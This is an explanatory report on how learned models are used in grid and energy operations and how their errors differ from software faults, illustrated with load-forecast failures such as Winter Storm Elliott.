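# Managing the risks of machine learning in energy operations

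## Where machine learning is used in energy operations

In machine learning, a computer fits a program's parameters to data instead of a programmer writing out the rules. The resulting program is called a learned model. Grid operators, utilities and other energy companies use learned models to forecast demand, screen the network for overloads, find failing equipment and advise control-room staff. This practice predates the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (McMenamin and Monforte, 1998) reported that electric utilities were beginning to forecast the next day's load with neural networks, a flexible family of learned models. According to *Targeted Residual Analysis*, the method was common by the early 2000s.

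The consequences of a wrong output depend on the task. Staff have some hours to notice a poor forecast of tomorrow's demand, but they don't have that long to notice a wrong command to a circuit breaker.

### What operating a power system involves

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must produce as much power as customers are using at each moment, plus losses. The grid's frequency is normally near 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, but when demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and frequency falls. If it falls far enough, relays cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. In many regions, one organisation, the system operator, is responsible for balancing supply and demand. For example, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90% of the state's load, with about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers,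 according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

Much of the balancing happens the day before. A large steam plant can need many hours to start, so the operator has to choose in advance which plants to have ready, a decision called unit commitment. Software looks for the cheapest schedule in which the planned output of all plants in every hour *t* equals the load forecast *D*(*t*), the predicted demand for that hour. The software takes this forecast as given. The plants must also hold back some capacity, the reserve *R*(*t*), in case the forecast is low or a plant fails, and no line may carry more than its rating. On the day itself, a second program, security-constrained economic dispatch, resets the output of the running plants about every five minutes, and automatic controls correct the remaining imbalance every few seconds.

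Keeping flows within limits is difficult because operators cannot send power down a chosen line. Power divides among parallel paths according to their electrical properties, and operators steer it indirectly by changing which plants generate and which lines are in service. When a line trips, its flow moves at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Operators therefore run the system so that it would stay within its limits if any single line, transformer or generator failed. Engineers call this N-1 security. In N-1 screening, which checks for it, a computer removes one element from a mathematical model of the grid, recalculates the flows, restores the element and moves on to the next. A network with 10,000 elements needs 10,000 such calculations in each pass. Checking every pair of failures would take about 50 million, which is one reason engineers want faster approximations.

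The energy management system (EMS) is the control-room software that does most of this work. It collects measurements from substations every few seconds through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Some readings are noisy or missing, so a program called a state estimator works out the voltages and flows that best fit the readings as a whole. N-1 screening starts from that estimate, and operators see the results as displays and alarms. Vendors are now building learned models into the EMS and the products around it, including those for outages and local distribution networks. Idaho National Laboratory's work in CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* includes an analysis of how they are doing this. A utility could therefore acquire a learned model through a routine software upgrade, without starting an AI project.

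### How developers train, validate and use a model

Load forecasting is a good example of how developers train a model. A developer collects several years of hourly records. Each record pairs inputs *x*, such as temperature, humidity, hour and type of day, with the load *y* that occurred. The model is a function *f*(*x*; *w*), where *w* stands for adjustable numbers called weights, often thousands. Training is a search for weights that make the average of (*y* − *f*(*x*; *w*))² small. McMenamin and Monforte explained neural networks to economists in these terms, as flexible nonlinear equations trained by nonlinear least squares.

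Electricity load does not change linearly with temperature, so a single straight line cannot fit the relationship well. PJM, which operates the grid in a region running from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, plotted a year of weekday load against temperature. It reported that one degree Fahrenheit shifted load by about 400 megawatts (MW) in the least sensitive part of the range and by about 2,600 MW on hot days (PJM, 2023).

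A model with enough weights can match its training records closely and still forecast badly. Developers therefore keep some records out of training and use them for validation, which means choosing between candidate models and deciding when to stop training. They run the final test on a third set of records that they haven't used for training or validation. For forecasts, the test period should come after the training period, because the model will be used to predict events later than those in its training records. In service, the model calculates a number from live inputs, and its weights normally stay fixed until someone retrains it.

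Some models learn without labelled examples of this kind. ERCOT's paper also covers autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal grid behaviour reconstructs abnormal readings poorly, and the mismatch serves as an alarm. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to rewards and penalties. For a power grid, most of that trial and error has to take place in a simulator.

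### From forecasts to control

The main uses differ in how much stands between the model's output and a change in the state of some equipment.

| Use | What the model produces | What comes before equipment responds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Expected load, wind or solar output | Commitment and dispatch software turns the number into instructions to plants |
| Screening and fault detection | A shortlist of dangerous failures, or an alarm | An engineer or a slower, fuller calculation examines the case |
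| Maintenance prediction | The chance that a component will fail | A planner schedules an inspection or repair |
| Advice to operators | A proposed action | An operator accepts or rejects it |
| Control | A setting or a switching command | Only the protection and limits around the equipment |

Forecasting is the longest-established use of machine learning in energy operations. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in the central United States from the Canadian border to the Gulf coast. At a planning conference of Indiana's utility regulator, MISO (2024) described two operational load forecasts. One gives hourly load for the next seven days and is updated every 15 minutes. The other covers the next six hours in five-minute steps. Both use a neural network combined with linear regression. The inputs are live and historical load, figures submitted by market participants,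 the type of day, and a weather forecast that includes temperature, humidity, wind and cloud. Staff can change the forecasts by hand before they are issued.

MISO uses these forecasts to make decisions in four rounds: a first commitment of plants more than 16 hours ahead, another between 16 and four hours ahead, a look-ahead inside three hours, and the five-minute market. Each round can correct some of the previous round's errors, but fewer plants can start in time. According to MISO, a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can produce an error of up to 2,000 MW in the load forecast, roughly the output of two big nuclear reactors. An operator holding, say, 3,000 MW of reserve would need two thirds of it to cover an error of that size, even if no equipment failed.

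PJM forecasts load using a blend of models and its dispatchers' judgement. Its hourly forecast covers the next seven days and starts from a weighted average of three vendors' weather forecasts, with the weights based on each vendor's past performance. PJM lists eight load models on one slide but counts 15 on another. Of the eight, four are neural networks, including one for sudden weather changes and one that uses a humidity-adjusted temperature. Two search the archive for similar past days. The last two blend forecasts, giving most weight to those that have performed best.

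Dispatchers choose among these and revise the forecast throughout their shift. PJM's older *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* explains that they have a choice because the best performer on holidays is often a tool that only suggests past days for the operator to pick from, as a holiday like Thanksgiving is unlike an ordinary Thursday. The operator plots the candidates and then raises or lowers the forecast. ISO New England has a similar arrangement. It uses neural networks and similar-day matching to produce an hourly forecast for the current day and the next six, and a human forecaster is responsible for it.

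The PJM forecast feeds unit commitment and decisions about which plants and lines may go out of service for maintenance. It does not feed the day-ahead market, which clears on the load that buyers bid. It reaches real-time dispatch through a five-minute forecast that contains no machine learning of its own. The five-minute forecast uses a smooth curve, a cubic spline, to join recent measured load to the hourly forecast. An error in a neural network can therefore pass through conventional software that is working as specified and into the instructions that power plants receive. On a large grid, forecasts may well affect more megawatts than all the other uses in the table combined, even though they seem the mildest.

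Some utilities are now adding a machine learning model to forecast the weather they use to predict load. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to use Google's WeatherNext 2, which predicts the weather from patterns in data instead of solving physical equations. In Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, Santee Cooper's finance chief, Tami Wilson, says that a one-degree variance changes load by about 100 MW, and that being caught short can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. She expects the model to save millions of dollars a year. Operators also have newer quantities to predict, and ERCOT has a tool that forecasts the charge left in grid batteries and the demand of large flexible customers.

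Engineers also use machine learning to screen faults in dynamic security assessment, which determines whether the grid would stay stable in the seconds after a fault. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, lists this among five cases chosen for study because of their maturity and the industry's interest in them. An exact answer requires a step-by-step simulation of each fault. A model trained on thousands of finished simulations can estimate the answer far faster, so engineers can use their computing time on the doubtful cases. The danger is that the model will wrongly classify some cases as safe, because nobody simulates those.

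The CIGRE cases also include sorting alarms and inspecting equipment from images, and ERCOT runs a detector for unusual price spikes and for prices that diverge between locations. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, put AI for planning studies and unit commitment on the agenda of a webcast (EPRI, 2026). In one common design for unit commitment, the learned model only proposes a starting schedule, and the ordinary optimiser then completes it. As long as the optimiser still enforces every constraint, a bad proposal does nothing worse than waste time.

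Maintenance models work over longer timescales. They use sensor readings and repair histories to estimate which transformer or breaker is likely to fail, and a planner decides how to respond. The New York Power Authority uses AI to check drone images for vegetation that threatens its lines. If such a model misses a tree, the consequence may not appear for months, which makes the error harder to trace.

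Control room operators have much less time to consider a model's advice, such as which plant to turn down to relieve an overloaded line. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time. Some newer products put a language model between the operator and the data. Operators can refuse a model's advice, but this safeguard is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

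Machine learning models still rarely control energy systems directly. Grids have had automatic control for decades, in relays and in the systems that hold frequency, but these follow written rules and fixed equations. ERCOT's paper describes how reinforcement learning could balance supply and demand or set prices, but neither of the current uses it covers involves direct control. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is growing in forecasting, asset monitoring and planning, but that security, regulation and operational risk limit it in real-time autonomous control.

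In a November 2024 white paper, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, proposed a shorter classification with three modes. In decision support, the model supplies information and people decide what to do with it. In co-pilot mode, the model works alongside the operator and suggests actions. In active control, the model's output operates equipment without a person approving each step. The modes are a convenient way to state what a model is permitted to do, but the same model can fall under different modes depending on how it is used. A load forecast is decision support when a dispatcher studies it, but closer to active control when dispatch software uses it without human review.

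### How widely companies have adopted it

The older surveys are now dated. CIGRE questioned 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, between late 2022 and early 2023. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports on about 110 experts with nearly the same make-up, so the two probably describe one survey and should not count as independent evidence. In the 2024 paper, 63% of respondents thought machine learning important for operating the power system, and about 35% put outage management, planning and the effects of weather among the high-priority uses not yet in place. NERC's white paper, two years old by late 2026, drew on 47 industry respondents, too few to give reliable percentages for a whole continent.

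The most specific figures on current use come from the survey behind L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, in which 62% of utilities used AI to forecast energy demand, 53% for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring, and 48% for customer service. The order is plausible and matches what system operators describe. The percentages are less reliable, because "using AI" can mean a neural network whose output has been used in unit commitment for twenty years or a trial in one department. They also don't measure how many decisions depend on AI output.

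In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for managing them. The commission said the actual extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported. A month later, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) found that uneven outputs and the inability to audit them were holding back wider deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it had acted as it did.

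### Nuclear plants and oil and gas

Equipment is a bigger problem in nuclear plants and oil and gas operations than on the grid, and minute-by-minute balancing of supply and demand is a smaller one. A nuclear unit usually runs at steady output, its safety systems are separate from its ordinary controls, and changes to them need formal review, so learned models fit most naturally in maintenance and diagnosis. Serious failures are rare, which leaves few examples to train on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored a study of possible uses in operating plants, *U.S. Nuclear Industry Survey on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, in which Ma, Bao and colleagues set out to review national and international data as well as each plant's own operating experience. In oil and gas, operators use models to monitor pumps, compressors, wells and pipelines. A gas pipeline holds some of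 its product under pressure, so supply and demand can differ for hours without harm, but a leak or an overpressure can kill people immediately, so operators install independent shutdown systems. From a survey covering both utilities and oil and gas, S&P Global (2026) reported aggressive adoption that was not always well managed, with inconsistent short-term returns.

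## How the errors of learned models differ from software faults

Engineers have found and repaired faults in control-room software for decades, and utilities have procedures for this work. A learned model can also contain coding mistakes, but it can make serious errors even when its code is correct. The usual procedures don't work well on those errors.

### How engineers repair a software fault

A conventional software fault is a mistake in code or configuration that makes a program depart from its specification. One such fault contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. That afternoon the alarm program in the energy management system (EMS) of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped without warning, so operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had touched trees and tripped.

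The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how the vendor, GE Energy, found the cause. Its staff searched about a million lines of code and reproduced the crash in a Florida laboratory by feeding alarms to the program while adding delays to slow it down. About eight weeks after the blackout, they identified a race condition, in which two processes could write to the same data structure at the same moment. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. GE Energy sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

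The engineers could do this because the program's specification required an alarm when a power line tripped, so nobody needed to debate whether it had failed. They could reproduce the failure, trace it to particular lines of code and change those lines without touching the rest. Earlier testing had not found the fault, and a GE Energy manager doubted that more tests would have. The software had run for over three million hours without triggering it.

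Some software faults produce believable numbers for a long time. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) publishes a forecast of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. According to CAISO's *Correction to Net Load Forecast on Today’s Outlook effective 12/11/24* (2024), the calculation had overcounted renewable output by 40 to 586 MW for 22 months, starting in February 2023. But once staff had found the mistake, they could say when it began, how large it was and what day the corrected figures would start.

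### Why the same repair fails on a learned model

A load-forecasting model has no complete specification. If developers could write down the correct load for every combination of weather, hour and type of day, they would not need to train a model. Instead, they have past examples and a target for average error, perhaps 2%. A miss of 6% on one afternoon does not breach that target, and it may not be a fault, since load is partly random. In an appendix to its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards institute, lists ways AI differs from traditional software, including a lack of "ground truth" (correct answers to compare with) and difficulty in deciding what to test.

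The error is usually easier to reproduce than it was in 2003. Engineers who have saved the inputs and weights can run the model again and get the same number. Finding the cause is harder, because the number results from thousands of weights and no single weight is wrong. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, warns that this opacity makes errors difficult to diagnose and correct and can lengthen recovery.

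A neural network does not normally crash on a strange input. It applies a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so it returns a number for any numeric input, even a physically impossible one. The output often lies within the range operators are used to seeing.

The nearest equivalent to a software patch is retraining, in which developers add the failed case to the training records and fit the weights again. Because the model uses the same weights for every case, retraining also changes its outputs on other cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of tested cases that are negative flips.

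Suppose an old N-1 screening model classifies 9,700 of 10,000 cases correctly and its replacement classifies 9,800 correctly. The replacement could have corrected 250 old errors and introduced 150 new ones, a negative flip rate of 1.5%. An engineer who had learned where the old model was weak would not know about the new errors. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that such flips can occur when developers change only the network's design and keep the same training data. Two models that differ only in their random starting weights can also disagree in this way on a significant number of cases, according to work reviewed in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021). Most of this research concerns image classifiers, but the cause, weights shared across predictions, is also present in energy models. Conventional software patches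 can break other functions too, but engineers can at least see which functions use the lines they changed.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Training fits the weights only to conditions that appear in the records, so the data do not support the model's output under other conditions. That output depends on the type of network. A network built from S-shaped curves levels off, while one built from straight segments continues along its last slope.

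*A Perfect Storm of Uncertainty*, by Itron, which sells forecasting software, gives an example from one weather station. Temperatures there stayed between about 12 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit from 2016 until 23 December 2022, when they fell below that range. A neural network whose output levels off outside that range would forecast nearly the same load at zero degrees as at 12, although electric heaters would be drawing much more power. According to S&P Global, grid operators' forecasts during the December 2022 storm missed by up to 9%, against a usual target of 3%.

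A learned model can fail even when the weather is ordinary. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) describes a building whose load dropped abruptly in August 2019 and stayed extremely low for days. The forecasting method looked up similar past periods and used what had followed them. Its developers had chosen its settings on validation records that contained no such episode, and its forecasts failed. In one failed forecast, the retrieved periods scored 0.980 out of 1 for similarity of load and 0.988 for similarity of weather. These high scores were no evidence that the model had seen similar conditions before, because the load score was a cosine similarity, which compares the shape of two profiles and ignores their size. A day with ten times the load in every hour would score 1.

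*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) attributes such failures to an implicit assumption that the statistical behaviour of load stays the same over time (stationarity). An input outside its training range is one sign that this behaviour has changed. When every input looks normal, the sign is a run of errors in the same direction, since random errors tend to change direction sooner.

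### Reliance on a coincidental pattern

Training strengthens any pattern that reduces error on the training records, whether or not the pattern reflects a causal relationship. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a link in the data that is irrelevant to the task, such as the link between a bird's species and the background of its photograph. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on such a link.

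A maintenance model could learn a misleading shortcut from where a utility installs its sensors. Suppose the utility first fits gas monitors to the transformers its engineers already consider likely to fail. In its records, transformers with monitors fail more often, so the model can score well by treating a monitor as a sign of likely failure. When the utility fits monitors to the rest of the fleet, the model will flag healthy transformers.

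*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reports that surgical skin markings and the hospital department where a scan took place have both influenced diagnostic models. In load forecasting, *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) points out that operators using an opaque network cannot verify whether a predicted ramp comes from temperature, the calendar or a spurious correlation.

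Ordinary test scores don't reveal a shortcut if the test records contain the same coincidence as the training records. The shortcut becomes apparent when accuracy falls sharply at another site or after a change of equipment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes models trained on data from particular MRI scanners that lost accuracy on data from other machines. An engineer can also change an input that should not matter, such as an equipment serial number, and see whether the output changes.

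### Stuck and missing readings

Sensors and communication links fail regularly, and the software that collects readings may fill a gap with the last good value, an average or zero. A learned model treats the substitute like any other reading. People also mistake substitutes for real readings. When FirstEnergy's servers failed in 2003, the control-room chart recorders kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, and investigators found no sign that any operator had noticed.

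A reading stuck at a plausible value can do more harm than an absurd one. If a load model receives missing July temperatures as zero degrees, the forecast will probably look so odd that a dispatcher rejects it. A temperature feed stuck three degrees too low looks normal, but on PJM's system, where each degree moved load by about 2,600 MW on hot days, such an error across the whole region would lower the forecast by about 7,800 MW.

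The best sign is in the inputs. Real measurements fluctuate slightly, so a reading that repeats to the last decimal place for an hour is suspect. When software fills a gap with an average, the substitute is harder to recognise unless the software also marks it.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Some models give a range, called an interval, as well as a single forecast. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval, so a 90% interval should miss about one time in ten. Developers often set the width from errors on past days, most of which were ordinary. Errors grow on difficult days, but the interval may not widen to match, so coverage can fall below 90%.

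*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) tested nominal 90% intervals from an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. The intervals covered 64.7% of true values in heatwaves and 58.3% in the Texas winter storm of February 2021. For comparison, if errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles while the interval stays the same, coverage falls from 90% to about 59%. The paper's own method, built to estimate uncertainty, covered 88.9% in the same storm. The comparison between the two models somewhat favours the new method, because the LSTM was designed to predict single values. An operator who set reserves from the LSTM's intervals would still have held too little.

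An average over the whole test period can hide the problem. If such a storm made up 2% of the hours and coverage were exactly 90% in the rest, overall coverage would still be about 89.4%. The problem shows up only when someone counts the misses separately for hot, cold and otherwise unusual hours.

### An objective that ignores what matters to operators

Training usually minimises squared error, so a forecast 1,000 MW too low counts the same as one 1,000 MW too high, and an error at three in the morning counts the same as an equal error at the evening peak. But the direction and timing of an error matter greatly to an operator. A forecast that is too high wastes money on plants that were not needed, while one that is too low can leave the system short of power.

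Training a model to minimize squared error can also flatten the peaks in its forecasts. Suppose load is equally likely to reach 50,000 MW at five or at six o'clock, and will be 48,000 MW in the other hour. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 49,000 MW for both hours. The model works as its developers specified, but its forecast is 1,000 MW below the peak that the operator must meet.

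Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, tested neural forecasters on 84,498 hourly records from CAISO's territory and argued that symmetric scores hide the risk of forecasting too low. They reported how often each model forecast too low and how much reserve would cover the extreme errors. They also checked for upward bias, since a model can reduce shortfalls by always forecasting too high.

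If a megawatt of shortfall costs nine times as much as a megawatt of surplus, the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the 90th percentile of possible load. In general, the right percentile is the cost of a shortfall divided by the sum of the two costs. Many operators still prefer an unbiased forecast with reserve added separately, because a margin built into the forecast is easy to count twice. In either case, a good average score is a warning sign if the forecasts are mostly too low at peak hours.

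### Errors shared through the weather forecast

Independent errors partly cancel. When ten utilities of equal size forecast their own loads and their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average error is about 32% of a single utility's. The general formula is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of a single utility's error, *n* is the number of utilities and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If they all use the same weather forecast and ρ rises to 0.7, the figure is about 85%, and most of the cancellation is lost.

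During California's heatwave of August 2020, companies scheduling demand in the day-ahead market underestimated the peak by 2,164 MW on 14 August and 2,023 MW on 15 August, about 4.5% each time, according to *Load forecasting, weather anomalies, data access are key to managing the grid* (Ait-Laoussine and Palazzi, 2021). CAISO, the state's grid operator, had to order rotating outages. One supplier, East Bay Community Energy, used a machine-learning forecast that was normally accurate to within 3%, but on those days its error was about as large as that of the system as a whole. When its staff and the forecasting vendor reran the model with the actual weather, the error for 15 August fell by nearly 70%.

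Ait-Laoussine worked for the supplier and Palazzi had co-founded the vendor, so both had an interest in blaming the weather forecast. But the rerun changed only the weather input, so it is good evidence that the forecast was at fault for this one supplier. The supplier responded by adding forecasts from several weather providers, which helps only if the providers make different errors. RenewEconomy, an Australian trade publication, reported that Australia's market operator found that all of its providers forecast temperatures too high in Adelaide West in extreme cold. Temperature forecasts that are too high on a cold morning lead to load forecasts that are too low.

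When neighbouring forecasts share an error, comparing them does not expose it, because they agree. The error becomes visible afterwards, when several organisations' forecasts turn out to have missed in the same direction at the same hour.

### Feedback from the forecast to the load

A forecast can change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in the early twentieth century that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economic activity it described. Predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-negating. A traffic warning that sends drivers to other roads is self-negating, and forecasts of peak demand often are too.

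Suppose tomorrow's load will be 80,000 MW if nobody intervenes, and the operator asks customers to cut 3,000 MW whenever the forecast reaches 78,000 MW. The model correctly forecasts 80,000 MW, customers respond, and the meters record 77,000 MW. The forecast now looks 3,000 MW too high. If developers retrain the model on many such days without recording the reductions, it will forecast 77,000 MW the next time the weather is similar. The operator then makes no request, and load reaches 80,000 MW. Retraining on that day pushes the forecast up again.

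*Performative Prediction* describes an old reply to Morgenstern, that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction equal to the outcome it causes. No such prediction exists in this example, because any forecast of 78,000 MW or more leads to demand of 77,000 MW, and any lower forecast leads to 80,000 MW. One would exist if customers responded gradually, for example by cutting half a megawatt for every megawatt by which the forecast exceeds 76,000 MW. A forecast *F* would then be correct when *F* = 80,000 − 0.5(*F* − 76,000), which gives about 78,667 MW.

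Texas has a strong version of this feedback. ERCOT divides transmission costs among large customers according to their demand at the system's peaks from June to September. A customer's charge is *C* × *x*/*S*, where *C* is the total cost, *x* is the customer's demand at the peak and *S* is the whole system's. Customers save money by predicting the peak and reducing demand then, which can move the peak to another time. In *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that the peak's exact timing has become harder to forecast since 2024, as batteries and responsive customers have multiplied.

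In simulations using data from ERCOT peak days, customers who responded to the average of others' past behaviour reliably lowered the peak. Those who reacted only to others' current behaviour produced more variable results and sometimes raised the peak when capacity was tight. A shared forecast could cause herding, with many customers moving demand into the same supposedly safe hour. These simulated results suggest that a peak forecast can become less accurate as more customers use it.

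One partial correction is to add the missing demand back to the records. PJM does this in its planning forecast by adding estimated reductions to metered load. *Addbacks and Energy Efficiency in the Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2024) illustrates this step with the December 2022 storm. The estimate can be wrong because nobody meters the power a customer would have used.

Feedback can affect maintenance models too. If a planner replaces every transformer that a model flags, none of them can fail in service, so nobody can tell from the records which warnings were right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as a case where training or validation data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions. To detect such a loop, staff need a record of how people responded to each output. In load forecasting, the sign is that errors differ between days with and without a request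 to reduce demand.

### The Department of Energy's four categories

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced an interim assessment with four categories of risk:

- unintentional failure modes of AI
- adversarial attacks against AI
- hostile applications of AI
- compromise of the AI software supply chain

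All the errors above belong to the category of unintentional failure. The scheme helps divide responsibility, because security staff can lead on the other three categories while forecasters and engineers handle this one. But it is too broad to guide testing, since a frozen thermometer and a badly chosen training objective fall into the same category but need different checks.

The categories also overlap in practice, because an attacker can cause many of the same errors deliberately. Someone with access to a temperature feed can shift it by a few believable degrees, and someone who can alter meter records can add a false pattern that the model learns when it is next retrained. In an adversarial attack on a model's inputs, the attacker makes small changes chosen to produce a large error, as when researchers put stickers on stop signs and a vision model classified them as speed limit signs.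 *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* cites research that explains such attacks as intentional exploits of spurious correlations the model has learned. A compromised model from a supplier could already contain the weakness. Hostile applications are different, since a criminal can use AI to attack a utility that has no learned models.

Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) contrasts the weaknesses of learned models with ordinary software vulnerabilities, which vendors catalogue and patch. A learned model's weakness can be inherent in how it learned its task, so there may be nothing to patch. Access controls, encryption and audit logs still protect the data and the model, according to CISA's guidance.

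### Are these errors new?

The National Academies' report argues that combining machine learning with physical systems introduces risks that were "previously non-existent or minimal" in traditional ones. It gives the example of a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat a human champion but lost easily to human pilots after a small change to the track. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two co-authors took nearly the opposite position in advice to NIST. They proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend those of older technology, Stanford HAI reported. They accepted that AI would bring some new challenges, but wanted to identify where existing frameworks fell short before anyone wrote a separate one.

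The comparison with older forecasting methods mostly favours Grotto. Utilities forecast load with regression, which fits a chosen equation to past data and can produce every error described above.

| Error | In a regression forecast | What a learned model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The fitted line extends past its data | Behaviour outside the data is harder to foresee |
| Coincidental pattern | Possible, but an analyst can inspect a few coefficients | Many more patterns can enter unseen |
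| Stuck or missing readings | Same problem | Little |
| Narrow intervals | Same problem if error spread grows | No simple standard formula widens the interval on unfamiliar inputs |
| Unsuitable objective | Ordinary least squares is also symmetric | Little |
| Shared weather error | Same problem | Little, unless many companies also use the same model |
| Feedback | Same problem | Automatic retraining can repeat the cycle faster |

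Conventional forecasting models have also needed corrections for extreme weather. PJM's *Load Forecast Supplement* reports that the company's 2024 planning forecast added a third cold-weather variable, which takes effect at very low temperatures. An analyst can see what that variable does and on which days it applies, whereas adding cold days to a neural network's training data changes the weights the network uses for every kind of day.

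State estimators are a better argument that the errors of learned models are new. An estimator never finds the exact state of the grid either, but it has more measurements than it needs. It searches for the state *x* that minimises the sum of (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))²/*σᵢ*², where *zᵢ* is a measurement, *hᵢ*(*x*) is the value that the network equations imply for it, and *σᵢ* is the meter's expected error. The remaining differences between *zᵢ* and *hᵢ*(*x*) are called residuals. When a reading or a line status is wrong, the measurements usually conflict with the equations, so the residuals are large or the program fails to converge.

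On the day of the 2003 blackout, MISO's state estimator still listed a line as in service after it had gone out, and at about 12:15 the program reported an unacceptably large mismatch. An analyst corrected the line's status but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. When staff restarted them, the outage of a second line prevented a solution. Although the program had detected the bad data, operators went without its help for most of the afternoon, and the tools did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

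A neural network trained to screen contingencies would accept a wrong line status and still return an answer, because it has no redundant measurements to check against each other and no equation that its output must satisfy. The error in a load forecast can't be measured until the forecast hour is over, and the error in classing an N-1 case as safe may never be seen, because that outage may never happen.

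Both older methods and learned models can fail without warning, though some of each provide a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A regression produces a prediction even for an input unlike its training data, but the standard formula for the variance of that prediction, *σ*²(1 + *x*₀ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*₀), grows as the new input *x*₀ moves away from the bulk of the training inputs *X*. An analyst who calculates it gets some warning. Among learned models, an autoencoder can provide a similar warning through the mismatch between an input and its reconstruction. State estimators, an older method, can miss a set of false readings that agrees with the network equations, because it leaves small residuals.

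Failures that stop a program are also much easier to count. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) found 103 reported losses of state estimation or real-time contingency analysis, the program that does N-1 screening. These were 47% of all reported EMS events in those years, and none of the EMS events led to a loss of customer load. Even this count is probably low for the later years, because many companies seem to have stopped reporting partial losses after a 2019 rule change. A learned model that kept running and returned a wrong but believable number would not have met the definition of a lost function.

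## What happened to load forecasts in storms and lockdowns

Most public evidence of machine learning models failing in energy operations concerns load forecasts, because operators often publish both the forecast and the actual load. The largest errors came when weather or people's behaviour changed abruptly. It is hard to tell how much of an error came from the model, because the published forecast also depends on a weather forecast and staff adjustments.

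### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Arctic air crossed the eastern United States on 23 and 24 December 2022. PJM forecast a peak of 126,968 MW for the 23rd, but load reached 136,010 MW. It forecast 121,723 MW for the 24th, but load reached 131,113 MW. The forecasts were about 9,000 MW too low on both days, or 6.6% and 7.2% of actual load. These figures come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), which adds back the demand that customers cut at PJM's request.

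PJM made the forecasts as usual, by blending the outputs of several models and letting staff adjust the result. It had trained the models on records from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which contained no cold as severe as Elliott's. The fall in temperature on 23 December was the steepest in at least ten years, and Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016. The lowest load on 24 December was higher than the highest load on that date in any of the previous ten years, so there were few similar past days to draw on. The training period did include the 2020 lockdowns, but PJM does not list them among the causes of the forecast error.

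Staff improved one of the two forecasts on 22 December by raising the next day's peak from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which reduced the eventual error by about 2,400 MW. Their judgement about the 24th was worse. While preparing that forecast, they saw load on the 23rd running below expectations and concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again the next day. PJM's holiday forecasts had usually been too high, and the team had changed its process in recent years to correct for that.

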